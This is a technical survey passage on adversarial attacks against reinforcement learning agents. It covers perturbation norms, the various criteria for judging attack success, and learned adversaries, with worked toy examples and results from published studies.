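# Attack budgets, success criteria and minimal attacks in reinforcement learning

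## How attacks on classifiers are measured, and what changes when decisions are linked

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Such agents play video games and control robots. Most of them now rely on neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to a network's input can often produce a badly wrong output. Researchers first studied this weakness in classifiers, networks that give each input one label from a fixed list, and the usual ways of describing an attack still come from that work.

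The United States standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an input an adversarial example if it stays close to the original under some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction. The trained model under attack is the victim, whoever chooses the change is the adversary, and the change, written $\delta$, is the perturbation. The adversary alters only the input, and the victim's weights stay fixed.

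### The size of a perturbation

An input is a list of numbers $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and the perturbed input is $x + \delta$. Four norms are in common use for the size of $\delta$:

- $L_0$ is the number of entries that change at all.
- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change.

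For $\delta = (0.1,\ 0,\ -0.3,\ 0)$ they come to 2, 0.4, about 0.32 and 0.3.

On large inputs, a perturbation can meet the usual limit in one norm and far exceed the usual limit in another. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. The usual $L_\infty$ limit for this collection is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every entry by that amount produces a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $L_2$ limit of 0.5. Conversely, a change of 0.5 to a single entry just meets the $L_2$ limit but is about 16 times the $L_\infty$ limit.

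The choice of norm affects which model looks safest, so calling a model "robust" means little without naming the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences under all four norms, and the defence that came first under $L_\infty$ was in the bottom half under each of the others.

### Two formulations and the numbers that follow from them

A minimum-norm attack is the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

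$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, $y$ is the correct label, $p$ specifies the norm, and the last condition requires the perturbed input to be a valid image with $d$ entries.

A fixed-budget attack is the most damaging perturbation within a limit $\varepsilon$:

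$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat a high loss and a small perturbation as competing goals, since a larger perturbation generally produces a more confident mistake.

Three algorithms come up again and again, including in work on agents:

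- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$, which moves every entry by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss that favours the adversary's chosen class, which makes it a minimum-norm method.

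A fixed-budget attack can also be used to estimate the minimum norm, by running it at many values of $\varepsilon$ and keeping the smallest value that works. Cinà and colleagues did this with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and it was among the best minimum-norm methods in their comparison.

The figures that papers report all come from one list of distances. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for input $x$, with $d(x) = 0$ where the classifier errs without any help. Over a test set $\mathcal{D}$, the success rate at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that fall within the limit:

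$$\text{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[d(x) \le \varepsilon]$$

Robust accuracy is $1 - \text{ASR}(\varepsilon)$, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals ordinary accuracy. The median distance is the limit at which about half the attacks succeed. If five images have distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, the median is 0.03. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 40%.

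Ranking models by a single point on each one's curve can mislead, because the curves fall at different rates and sometimes cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

No formula gives the smallest perturbation that fools a neural network, so an algorithm has to search for it and may miss it. The size of a reported "minimal" attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum. Missed attacks can only make the measured success rate too low and robust accuracy too high. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of published attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per input. They scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best result of all the attacks combined, with 100% as a perfect match. Under $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%. On the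 same classifiers, the version in another software library scored about 26%, because its default setting used five random starting points instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller limits.

### The vocabulary of linked decisions

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

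An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t$$

If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, every reward counts in full, but if it is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a third as much as an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces the agent's goal as an undiscounted sum of expected rewards, while Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, discount from the start. The damage an attack does is the return loss, which is the victim's return without the attack minus its return under it. The same attack can therefore have different return losses under different discount factors.

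Three more quantities describe how much a decision is worth. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates these with chess, where $V$ is the score of a position under a fixed way of playing, $Q$ is the score of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's usual play.

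The Q-function splits into a part for now and a part for later:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

A classifier's mistake has only the first part. It costs whatever it costs on that image, and the next image arrives regardless.

### Where an adversary can intervene

In many tasks the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. The adversary can falsify that observation. It can also replace the agent's action before it reaches the motors, change the dynamics (for example, by pushing a robot or altering the friction of the floor), or corrupt the rewards.

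As Schott and colleagues point out, a false observation leaves the real situation untouched, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the agent does. A push changes the next state directly, whatever the agent decides, and that change affects everything that follows. A deployed agent with a fixed policy no longer learns from its rewards, so corrupting them does not change its behaviour. Corrupting rewards during training, however, can have severe effects. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that corrupts rewards adaptively and, in small tabular problems, installs a harmful policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

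Observations are the closest match to a classifier's input, and most of the measures carried over from classifiers concern them.

### What does not carry over

In 2017, researchers applied FGSM to game-playing agents with few changes, treating each frame as an image and the chosen action as its label. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues objected that this ignores much of what makes attacking an agent different from attacking a classifier, and their objections still hold.

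The most basic difficulty is that nobody hands the agent a correct action for each step. The formulas above need a label $y$, and the usual substitute is the action the victim would have taken anyway. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write a typical objective of this kind. For an observation $o$ and the victim's preferred action $a^*$, the adversary solves

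$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \pi(a^* \mid o + \delta)$$

The standard for a successful attack on a classifier does not take reward into account. The perturbation makes the victim's preferred action less likely, but the action it takes instead may be disastrous, harmless or an improvement. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on the game Space Invaders in which perturbations aimed at particular actions, frame by frame, substantially raised the score of a DQN agent (one that acts on a learned Q-function). Each changed action in that experiment would count as a successful attack by the classifier standard.

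An agent's actions also affect its later inputs. A classifier's test set is fixed, and averaging over it makes sense because attacking one image leaves the others unchanged. With an agent, one changed action can lead to states that the victim would never otherwise have visited, where it may act badly without further interference. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory for this reason. The share of steps on which the attack succeeded therefore has no fixed denominator, since the attack affects which steps occur.

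The outcome of an attack on an agent is also graded. Lin and colleagues judge such an attack by how much reward it takes away, a measure with no built-in threshold for success. The minimum-norm problem for classifiers has a simple constraint because a label has either changed or it hasn't. For an agent, "the smallest attack that succeeds" is undefined until someone specifies how much return loss is enough.

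Finally, the adversary can choose whether to attack at each step of an episode. Lin and colleagues count $2^L$ possible attack patterns for an episode of $L$ steps, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about $10^{301}$ for a thousand. Each pattern has a list of perturbation sizes, $\|\delta_1\|, \dots, \|\delta_L\|$. The choice of norm determines how each size is measured, but not whether a "small" attack is one with a small largest entry, few nonzero entries, or a small total.

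### A ten-step example

The differences are easy to compute in a toy task with ten-step episodes. At each step, the victim gets a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one. At nine of the steps, a wrong action has no other effect. Step 4 is a narrow bridge, where a wrong action also ends the episode, so the victim gets no reward for that step or any later one.

The adversary perturbs the victim's observations, and the same norm measures the perturbation at every step. Changing the victim's action takes a perturbation of size 0.1 at an ordinary step and 0.3 on the bridge. Without an attack, the victim always acts correctly and earns an undiscounted return ($\gamma = 1$) of 10.

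| Step | Size needed to change the action | Value $V$ on arrival | $Q$ of the wrong action | Advantage of the wrong action | Return if only this step goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 (bridge) | 0.3 | 7 | 0 | −7 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 9 |

If we treat the ten observations as ten test images, the median minimal distance is 0.1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the success rate is 90% and robust accuracy is 10%, because only the bridge observation withstands the attack. By these measures the victim is strongest at the bridge, where an attack needs three times the perturbation needed anywhere else. A mistake there also does seven times as much damage.

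The success rate is also a poor guide to damage. If the adversary attacks only the bridge, the episode lasts four steps and one of the four actions is wrong. The success rate is then 25%, but the return falls by 70%.

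## What counts as a successful attack

Researchers have judged attacks by the victim's actions, its return, and particular outcomes such as a crash or a lost game. An attack can succeed by one of these criteria and fail by another, so a success rate of 90% means little unless the criterion is stated.

### A changed action

The success test most like the one used for classifiers is whether the victim acts differently at an attacked step. *ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) uses this test for a family of gradient attacks on game-playing and robot-control agents. Its success rate is the fraction of attacked steps at which the attack succeeds. A non-targeted attack succeeds if it makes the victim take an action other than the one it preferred. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim takes the action the adversary wanted, regardless of the effect on reward.

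A robot's action is a list of continuous motor commands, and almost any perturbation shifts it a little. Ali and colleagues therefore count an action as changed only if its mean absolute difference from the original is above 0.1, and the success rate depends on this threshold.

They also report the average reward, which often disagrees with the share of actions changed. On the game BankHeist, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed every action of an undefended DQN agent whether it ran for 20 iterations or 1,000, but the agent scored about 550 with 20 iterations and 0 with 1,000. A second agent was trained to be robust with a method called RADIAL. Under the same $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, FGSM changed 47% of this agent's actions and PGD changed 99%, yet the agent scored 0 under FGSM and about 2 under PGD.

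The largest gap came from a simulated walking robot with another defence, ATLA, which earned a reward of about 4,000 when nobody attacked it. The strongest ACADIA variants changed all of its actions and reduced the reward to about 320. The 20-iteration Carlini-Wagner attack changed 82% of them and reduced it to −7. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore did more damage while changing fewer actions, but the attacks used different norms, so the comparison doesn't show which is stronger for its size.

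The ten-step toy task shows the same mismatch, because a mistake on the bridge costs so much more than any other:

| Steps where the action changes | Steps played | Share of actions changed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 4 (bridge) | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| All nine ordinary steps | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |

An adversary who changes every action except the one on the bridge still does less damage than one who changes only the first four.

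Action change remains a popular target because computing it takes little work. The adversary needs the victim's network and a gradient, and doesn't have to simulate the rest of the episode. Many researchers design an attack to change actions and then judge it by return. The best-known attack of this type, Maximal Action Difference, pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as possible from their usual values. It is included in the code library that accompanies *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which also has attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

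### A more likely worst action

A changed action may be nearly as good as the original. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by defining an attack as any perturbation that makes the worst action more probable, where the worst action $a_w$ is the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state. For discrete actions, the adversary solves

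$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log \pi(a_w \mid s+\delta), \qquad a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$$

within a limit on the $L_2$ norm of $\delta$.

An attack can meet the usual objective, lowering the probability of the best action, without making the worst action more likely. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and accelerating would be a disaster. A perturbation that shifts these to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05 changes the most probable action from braking to coasting, but it halves the chance of disaster. One that shifts them to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2 doubles that chance, and Pattanaik and colleagues would count it as an attack. If the car always takes its most probable action, though, it still brakes under this second perturbation.

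Their algorithm applies a stricter test than their definition requires. It tries several perturbations along the gradient, finds the action the victim would take under each, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest Q-value. In the balancing task Cart-pole and the driving task Mountain Car, this attack reduced reward more than the 2017 FGSM attack did.

The criterion depends on an accurate Q-function. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the victim's Q-values are close to optimal, and note that nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. A trained agent also has little recent experience of actions it has learned to avoid, so its estimates may be poor for those actions, which are the ones that matter here. A Q-value is also an estimate of the return if the victim follows its normal policy afterwards, but the victim won't do this if the attack continues.

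Even with perfect Q-values, the criterion only ranks actions within one state. In the toy task, the wrong action is the worst action at every step. Making it more likely counts equally as a success at step 1, where the action lowers the return by 1, and on the bridge, where it lowers the return by 7.

### A lower return

Measuring the expected return avoids these problems, because it includes the consequences of each action and of every later perturbation. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define success this way. If $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing perturbations and $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is the victim's value function under attack, an attack succeeds when

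$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi,\nu}(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

With "greater than or equal to" in the definition, an adversary who does nothing succeeds. This also weakens the theory that Zhang and colleagues build on the definition. Their necessary and sufficient conditions both contain a term that sums the change in probability over all actions. Probabilities sum to 1 with or without an attack, so this term is always 0. Every attack therefore meets the necessary condition, and only attacks that leave the victim's action probabilities unchanged can meet the sufficient condition.

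Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't depend on those theorems. In one, a four-wheeled robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When the adversary spread its perturbation evenly over all the sensor readings, the robot strayed slightly but still reached the goal. With the same budget concentrated on the readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and never arrived. Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing attacks by how much they change behaviour overlooks this kind of difference, since a victim can often switch to other actions and earn about as much.

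Replacing "≥" with ">" rules out the empty attack but still counts trivial ones as successes, such as an attack that lowers the return from 10 to 9.99. Setting a threshold $c$ and requiring a return of $c$ or less fixes this. It also supplies the yes-or-no constraint that a minimum-norm attack requires.

The threshold can apply to the average return or to each episode's return, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two adversaries. Take $c = 5$ in the toy task. One adversary changes four ordinary actions in every episode, so the return is always 6. Another changes the bridge action in half the episodes and does nothing in the rest, so the returns are 3 and 10, with an average of 6.5. The first adversary lowers the average more, but neither lowers it to 5, so both fail if the threshold applies to the average. If it applies to each episode, the first adversary never succeeds and the second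 succeeds in half the episodes.

The value of $c$ also needs a justification. Two mistakes at ordinary steps are enough for an attack to succeed at $c = 8$, while five are needed at $c = 5$. If a return of 5 has no meaning for the task, the size of the smallest successful attack mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of $c$.

### A goal chosen by the adversary

Some adversaries want the victim to end up somewhere in particular. Besides an attack that strikes only at critical moments, Lin and colleagues proposed an "enchanting attack", which lures the victim to a target state $s_g$ within $H$ steps. It works as follows:

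1. A video-prediction model forecasts the frame that would follow from a given sequence of actions.
2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats.
3. The adversary uses the Carlini-Wagner method to perturb the current frame so that the victim takes the first planned action.
4. After the victim acts, the adversary plans again from the new state, which lets it recover from perturbations that failed.

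To choose targets without bias, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played $H$ random actions, and recorded the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. They counted the attack as successful if the distance between the final frame and the target frame, divided by a constant based on the image resolution, was at most 1. For $H$ below 40, the success rate was above 70% in three of five Atari games. The exceptions were Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately.

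These figures measure control but provide little information about harm, since a randomly chosen target may be a good position for the victim. Distance between images is also a crude measure of distance between situations. In Pong, for example, the ball covers only a few pixels, but its position can decide the point. When $H$ is very small, a victim that was not attacked would probably finish near many of the targets anyway.

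Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a reward function $r^A$ of the adversary's choosing. The adversary looks for perturbations that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In one test on Pong, the adversary earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen. A second network, placed in front of the victim's, was trained to produce the perturbations while the victim's weights stayed frozen. Without the attack, the eight victims hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it far more often and matched agents that had trained for that goal from the start.

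This formula covers several of the other criteria. Setting $r^A = -r$ gives the attack that minimises the victim's return, and a reward given only in one state gives the luring attack. An attack can also succeed under this formula with little or no loss in the victim's return. For example, an adversary could send a delivery robot to the wrong address while the robot collects nearly all its usual rewards for smooth driving.

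### A safety violation

In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a reward and a separate cost $c(s,a)$ for breaking a rule. The agent has to maximise its return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $\kappa$. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call an attack effective if it raises the expected total cost, and stealthy if it doesn't lower the return.

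Maximising an agent's reward has been found to be one of the best ways to make it unsafe. By definition, the optimal safe policy has the highest return of all policies that stay within the cost limit. Any policy with a higher return must therefore exceed the limit, so an adversary who raises an optimal agent's return above its normal level has made it unsafe.

In the task Car-Run, a simulated car earns reward for going fast and incurs costs for speeding or for crossing a boundary. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the maximum-reward attack raised the average return from 561 to 625 and the average cost from 0.16 to 184. The return loss is −64, so anyone who tracked only return would conclude that the attack had helped. Across the tasks, Maximal Action Difference lowered reward well but mostly failed to raise costs, perhaps because a victim that performs badly stays away from the risky states.

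The argument holds for an optimal agent and a strong enough adversary, but in practice the agent can be suboptimal or the adversary too weak. In Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack raised the cost from 4.6 to 20 but also cut the return from 707 to 122, a drop that anyone monitoring the drone's reward would have noticed.

Cost is also an incomplete measure of success. Liu and colleagues count an attack as effective if it raises cost at all, even if the cost stays far below $\kappa$, so an effective attack need not break the safety limit. A low cost can also mean that the agent does nothing. One of their robustly trained drones had zero cost under all three attacks in their main comparison, but its return was 0.3, against 346 for the ordinary agent. They marked such agents as failures, with a cut-off at 30% of the ordinary agent's unattacked return. Their own adversarial training did better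 on Car-Run, where a version trained against cost-maximising attacks had a cost of only 0.02 under the maximum-reward attack and lost about 10% of its normal return.

### A lost game

In a two-player game, an adversary can attack by playing as the opponent, without tampering with the victim's input. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated humanoid robots. They kept the victim's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it, rewarding the opponent only for winning. Training the opponent took less than 3% as many time steps as training the victim had.

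In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An adversary trained as the blocker never stands up but lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary, which shows that it had been losing because it could see the blocker.

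No norm limit applies here, because the adversary can create any observation that the rules and the physics allow. Winning alone doesn't distinguish an attack from simply playing well, since any stronger player would also win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore used computing time as a second measure of success alongside the win rate. They also looked for an adversary that beats the victim but loses to players whom the victim can beat, since this points to a specific weakness.

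The victim was KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but lost to human amateurs. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Those wins depended on the scoring rules, under which a few stranded stones can cost a player a large territory. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so the losses were fair, but they were little evidence of its skill in a fight.

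Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It still won 95.7% when the patched KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. It won 72% against the unpatched KataGo examining 10 million positions per move. A win rate against a program that searches therefore needs to be reported with the search budget.

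Later defences have followed the same pattern:

- Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A freshly trained adversary then won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.
- KataGo's developers added the ring positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped working. Wang and colleagues' retrained adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move.
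- *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new adversary that won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move and had more than twice as much of this training.

A low win rate for one known adversary shows that the victim resists that adversary, but a different adversary could still win often.

### A failed task

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and the natural test for them is whether the robot completes the task. Defences for these models are recent. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists STRONG-VLA (2026), which uses adversarial training and was evaluated on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

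The failure rate under attack should be reported alongside the failure rate without an attack. If a robot completes 80% of its trials normally and 20% under attack, its failure rate under attack is 80%, but the attack accounts for only 60 percentage points of that. Failure can also include very different outcomes. A robot arm that freezes above a cup and one that knocks the cup onto somebody's lap have both failed to pick it up, and if trials have a time limit, an arm that would have picked up the cup later can also be counted as failing.

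### Return or task-specific harm

Return is a good candidate for the common measure. Every reinforcement learning task has one, so success doesn't need a new definition for each environment. Return is also graded and takes delayed consequences into account. In some games it is equivalent to the win rate. If a player gets 1 for a win and −1 for anything else, with no discounting, a win rate of $p$ gives an expected return of $2p - 1$. Gleave and colleagues' blocker, with a win rate of 86%, would average 0.72.

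The argument against using reward to judge an attack is that designers choose rewards to train good behaviour in normal conditions. Those rewards may not reflect the severity of events that a well-trained agent almost never causes. Suppose the bridge in the toy task comes at step 10 instead of step 4. A wrong action there still sends the victim over the edge, but there are no later rewards to lose. The return is therefore 9, the same as after any ordinary mistake, even though the fall is just as bad as before.

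Measures of harm require someone to decide what counts as harm in each task, their results are hard to compare between tasks, and an idle agent can look perfectly safe. Return loss is the better default where the reward covers everything the operator cares about, as in most games. Where it doesn't, it is more informative to follow Liu and colleagues, who give harm its own cost, add it up over the episode in the same way as reward, and report both totals. On Car-Run, reporting both reveals an attack that would have looked like an improvement if judged by return alone.

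## Limits on the size of the perturbation at each step

The simplest way to limit an attack on an agent is to apply the limit used in attacks on classifiers at every step. The adversary may change each observation by at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of how much it changed earlier ones. Most research on attacked agents uses this per-step budget.

### The classifier attack on every frame

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) set the pattern in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, where they applied FGSM to every frame that a trained game-playing agent saw. They had to adjust the attack for DQN agents, which always take the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to compute the perturbation. The agent still chose actions as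 before.

They also wanted to compare norms at the same $\varepsilon$. Changing all $d$ entries of an input by $\varepsilon$ gives an $L_2$ norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ and an $L_1$ norm of $\varepsilon d$, so they used those values as the limits. Their agents saw the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels, which makes $d$ = 28,224. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, the limits are:

| Norm | Limit | What it allows |
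|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 0.001 | Every pixel may change by 0.001 |
| $L_2$ | 0.168 | One pixel may change by 0.168, or all of them by 0.001 |
| $L_1$ | 28.2 | 28 pixels may go from black to white |

Of these limits, $L_\infty$ is the strictest and $L_1$ the loosest, because any perturbation that meets the $L_\infty$ limit also meets the $L_2$ limit, and any that meets the $L_2$ limit also meets the $L_1$ limit. A perfect adversary would therefore do at least as much damage under $L_1$ as under the others. Huang and colleagues found that $L_1$ attacks lowered the return most at a given $\varepsilon$, but the way they matched the limits allowed those attacks a larger set of perturbations.

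The attacked agents were trained with DQN, TRPO or A3C to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest or Space Invaders. In many cases, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.001 was enough to cut the undiscounted return by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is rounded to the nearest step. An adversary could use such a perturbation only by altering the numbers after that rounding, just before they enter the network. The $L_1$ attack made visible changes. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

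### The adversary's task as a decision process

FGSM picks each perturbation without considering later steps. To describe an adversary that plans ahead, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one item to the ordinary kind, a set $B(s)$ of the observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. With a norm limit, the set is

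$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

but it can also be, for example, every position within a satellite receiver's margin of error. The adversary $\nu$ chooses $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the victim acts on $\hat{s}$.

If the victim's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own:

1. Its state is the true state $s$.
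2. Its action is the choice of an observation $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.
3. The next state follows from the victim's reaction, with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s,a)$.
4. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, r(s,a)$.

The limit must renew at every step so that $B(s)$ depends only on the current state and the adversary doesn't have to track how much perturbation it has already used. With one total budget across all steps, the perturbations available in a state could differ between visits, so the adversary's state would have to include the remaining budget. A victim with memory would complicate the task in a similar way, because its reaction would also depend on earlier observations.

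Markov decision processes have well-known solutions. Under mild conditions a best policy exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory, so the same is true of the best adversary $\nu^*$. The victim's value under that adversary satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow:

$$V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s') \right]$$

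Only the policy takes the false observation as input, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state. For $\gamma$ below 1, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the correct values. Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss in value is at most the largest shift the adversary can cause in the victim's action probabilities, times a constant that depends on the discount factor.

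The ten-step toy task has a fixed end, so the equation can be solved backwards from step 10, even with $\gamma = 1$. Take $\varepsilon$ = 0.1:

- At steps 5 to 10 the adversary can change every action, so the victim arrives at step 5 with an expected return of 0.
- On the bridge at step 4, a perturbation of 0.1 is too small. The victim earns 1 and moves on to a future worth 0, so the value is 1.
- At steps 1 to 3 the adversary changes the action again, and the value stays at 1.

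The worst possible return at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 is therefore 1. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 lets the attack cause a wrong action on the bridge too, but this lowers the return only from 1 to 0. The advantage of −7 for that action applies only if the victim acts normally afterwards. Under an attack on every step, the victim loses the six later rewards whether or not it falls, so the fall lowers the return by only 1.

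An exact solution also shows how much of the weakness comes from the task itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved a small grid world in which the adversary could misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent used no neural network, and its policy was optimal without an adversary. Under the best adversary, it repeatedly walked into a trap and never reached its goal. A policy that remembered past observations earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary.

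### Learned adversaries

Robots and video games have too many states for an exact solution, so the same 2021 work trains the adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step, a neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm trims to lie inside $B(s)$. Training requires no access to the victim's weights or gradients, but the adversary has to interact with the victim for many episodes.

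The method works poorly on images, because the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the search with a two-part method called PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. An "actor" then uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ that pushes the behaviour as far as possible in that direction. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director only chooses a target action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, compared with thousands of pixels.

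Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the most damaging attacks lies on the boundary of the allowed perturbations, so in principle an attacker loses nothing by always using the largest perturbation allowed. But PA-AD needs access to the victim's network, unlike the earlier learned adversary.

The table gives average returns from Sun and colleagues, all under $L_\infty$ limits. The first four tasks are simulated robots trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the rest are Atari games played by DQN agents. The step-by-step attack is Maximal Action Difference for the robots and the method of Huang and colleagues for the games.

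| Task | $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Step-by-step attack | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
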